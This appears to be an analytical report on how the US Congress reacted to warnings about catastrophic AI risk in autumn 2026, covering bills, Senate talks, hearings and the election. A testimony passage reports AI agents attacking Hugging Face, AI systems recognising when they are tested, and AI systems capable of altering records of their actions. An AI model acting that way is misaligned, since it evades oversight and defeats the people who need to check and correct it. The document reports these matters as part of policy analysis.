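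Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, signed the letter alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. They agreed that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The first two groups would probably not have signed if people who work on present harms had generally seen such warnings as a distraction. As a concession, they accepted a letter that called rules on children's chatbots important but left them out of its minimum demands.

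### What the leaders put on the calendar

The House had four working days left before the elections. Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres and then send members home for six weeks. He gave no sign of planning a broader bill on AI. In a television interview, he said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

The choice is one of the few direct observations of how legislators divide their time between the two agendas. In the week after the risk of extinction led the news, the House leadership made time for a bill about data centers but not for the pending bills about the most powerful models. One week in one chamber proves little, but the choice is the opposite of what the Distraction Argument predicts.

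Disagreement about the text was the obstacle in the Senate. On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their evaluation bill, writing that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Bipartisan cooperation mattered because most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Solender (2026) explained in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw a broader willingness to regulate but perhaps no quick way to pass a law.

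That caution proved right. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the earliest a committee could now vote on the bill was the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that." The bill had seemed a week away, and it was now delayed by at least six weeks.

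### What the doubters said

Some of the resistance came from people who did not believe the warnings. On 14 September Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but such a call could equally suggest that some of them were afraid. The same day he said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June makes that claim more plausible, at least for a president who wants to use those powers.

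Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported his view that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could contain the risks. Coxon, by contrast, thought competition was the reason nobody would stop. Michael was speaking during a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk.

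Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, by contrast, criticized "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He did not deny the risks but thought the companies should take responsibility for them. When asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

Bessent's reply that each company should restrain itself is reasonable for a company that can slow down without losing its place. It does not address executives who fear that a rival will overtake them, because they are asking for a rule that binds everyone. Bessent had the same worry about countries, saying, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese."

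Even so, the administration was preparing for some of the dangers its members played down, including loss of control. In September Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Trump said in the same period that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

Members of Congress could support the same measure with very different levels of alarm. A senior Democrat on a House committee shared some Republicans' doubts. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because its members could learn about AI and "do that work for me". Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful,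 and prudent policymaking" and said AI needed to flourish.

### The hearing of 30 September

The day after the Senate talks stalled, Hawley chaired a hearing on advanced AI in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He could use the hearing to put evidence on record and press the companies, but not to advance the catastrophic-risk bill, which needed approval from Cruz's Commerce Committee. Supporters of a select committee hoped to fix this sort of scattered responsibility. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján had argued on 29 September that Congress needed one panel to coordinate AI policy.

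In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research. He gave about a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. He said that a group of about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that a company with automated research could run groups hundreds of times larger. In his view, people at the company would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what it was doing.

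He also gave reasons to expect that misbehaviour would become harder to detect:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about behaviour elsewhere.
- Developers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning as it works, but that is becoming less reliable.
- Systems that are very good at hacking could alter the records of what they did.

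Kokotajlo asked for much more openness about incidents, since METR had been able to investigate only one of several and had spent just six days at the company. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for research and development. He suggested cutting that share to 10%, which would leave research and development with about a fifth of its current computing power if the total stayed the same.

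Kokotajlo's proposal answers Bessent's complaint, made three days later, that people who raised the alarm offered no solutions. It may not work. A company might find ways to do the same research with less computing power, and officials would need to tell research apart from ordinary use of a model. But the proposal can be tested, because progress towards automated research should visibly slow if companies are holding back.

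### A new majority and a longer list

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Three days later Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) described plans for bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. Chuck Schumer, then the favourite to become Senate majority leader, made protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres one of his priorities.

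Others wanted more attention to advanced AI. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Schumer and his rival for the leadership, Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" covering independent evaluation, cyberattacks and biological threats (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). Hickenlooper also wanted the party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) reported a similar plan from Gallego, who also wanted an agreement with China and Russia modelled on arms control. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further on 7 December, calling for an immediate pause on both advanced models and data centre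 construction.

Sorted by subject, the main announcements look like this:

| Subject | What Democrats announced |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Protection from higher electricity bills (Schumer); one large bill on electricity, water and secrecy (Greg Landsman); a pause on construction (Slotkin) |
| Present harms | Clearer liability when AI systems act harmfully (Trahan) |
| Jobs | Concern about entry-level work, without a specific measure (Hickenlooper) |
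| Chips | A pause on sales to China (Slotkin) |
| Advanced-AI risk | Independent testing (Trahan); bans on self-improving AI (Gallego, possibly Hickenlooper); a pause (Sanders, Casar, Slotkin) |

Advanced AI takes up a larger share of this list than of earlier federal documents, about one in 18 of which mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The comparison is loose, because the list consists of promises by people who had already decided to talk about AI, and reporters chose which promises to publish. Some entries also belong in two rows. For example, Trahan's liability bill could help people injured by a chatbot as well as victims of a rogue agent.

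The proposals on data centres are the easiest to act on, because they concern voters' electricity bills and lawmakers can use familiar tools such as electricity rates and building permits. On jobs, by contrast, Hickenlooper wrote that AI was removing "the first rung of the traditional career ladder", and Casar's August letter had warned of mass unemployment, but neither letter proposed a labour policy. That omission would be surprising if lawmakers were focusing on present harms and neglecting AGI, or the reverse.

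Chips fit the rivalry with China better than either agenda. In early December, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, according to a headline from the Associated Press, which also published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). People who fear Chinese dominance and people who fear uncontrolled AI can both support tighter controls on chips, but they would disagree about what American companies should do with the time gained.

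The plan for a select committee survived the election. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats about the fastest way to set limits on AI. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the party, called for a committee shared by the House and Senate, saying the danger from automated AI research was urgent enough to justify one. House Democrats had been less sure in September, when some feared a new panel would take work away from their own committees.

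Even with a Senate majority, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass these plans. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a Trump veto if every senator voted. An override would also need two thirds of the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, suggested that Democrats might attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass every year. He thought a law was more likely than most people expected, especially after a crisis.

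### What closed, and why

The gap narrowed most in what politicians said. Before September, few members of Congress discussed the risk of human extinction from AI. Then, within days, dozens were demanding action, and even members who rejected the warnings felt they had to respond to them.

Congress made less progress on legislation. Lawmakers gave new attention to existing proposals, promised a few new ones, and nearly agreed on a bipartisan Senate bill. There was a little progress on hearings. Hawley held his, and in October House Democratic committee leaders asked five companies to report actions by their AI tools that the designers had not intended. Those requests will carry more weight from January, when Democrats can compel executives to testify.

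No federal law on advanced AI appears to have followed by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches still in committee. Yet 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything in the table above, however, so a senator could not tell from the poll which bill to vote for.

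Coxon's warning is the obvious explanation for the surge in talk about AGI among members of Congress, because it came first and they responded to it by name. It explains the bills less well, since most of the main ones already existed. Earlier resignations over safety drew much less reaction, so something besides the warning must have changed.

The summer's incidents may well have prompted the calls for action in Congress. Casar and colleagues had cited them in demanding hearings a month before Coxon resigned, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited them when they asked for a vote. An incident also gives legislators something definite to investigate, unlike a prediction. But 19 Democrats and no Republicans signed the August letter, and the House leadership did not schedule the hearings. It seems that legislators drew much of their argument from the incidents, and that Coxon's resignation led a larger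 group to make it that week.

The election may matter more for what happens next. By June, Democrats had set up a panel to choose AI policies for a future majority and were already split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). They would probably have brought AI bills to the new Congress even without a warning from Anthropic. Landsman called the issue "so straightforward" in September, but the June split suggests his own party may not agree. Anger about data centres was a separate pressure and helps explain why electricity bills come first in Schumer's plans.

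These causes overlap too much to separate with evidence from one autumn, but they would lead to different outcomes in 2027. If the warnings were the main cause, interest in advanced AI should fade once news coverage declines, as it did after earlier resignations. The hearings and bills should continue even in months without new warnings or resignations if the change of majority matters more.
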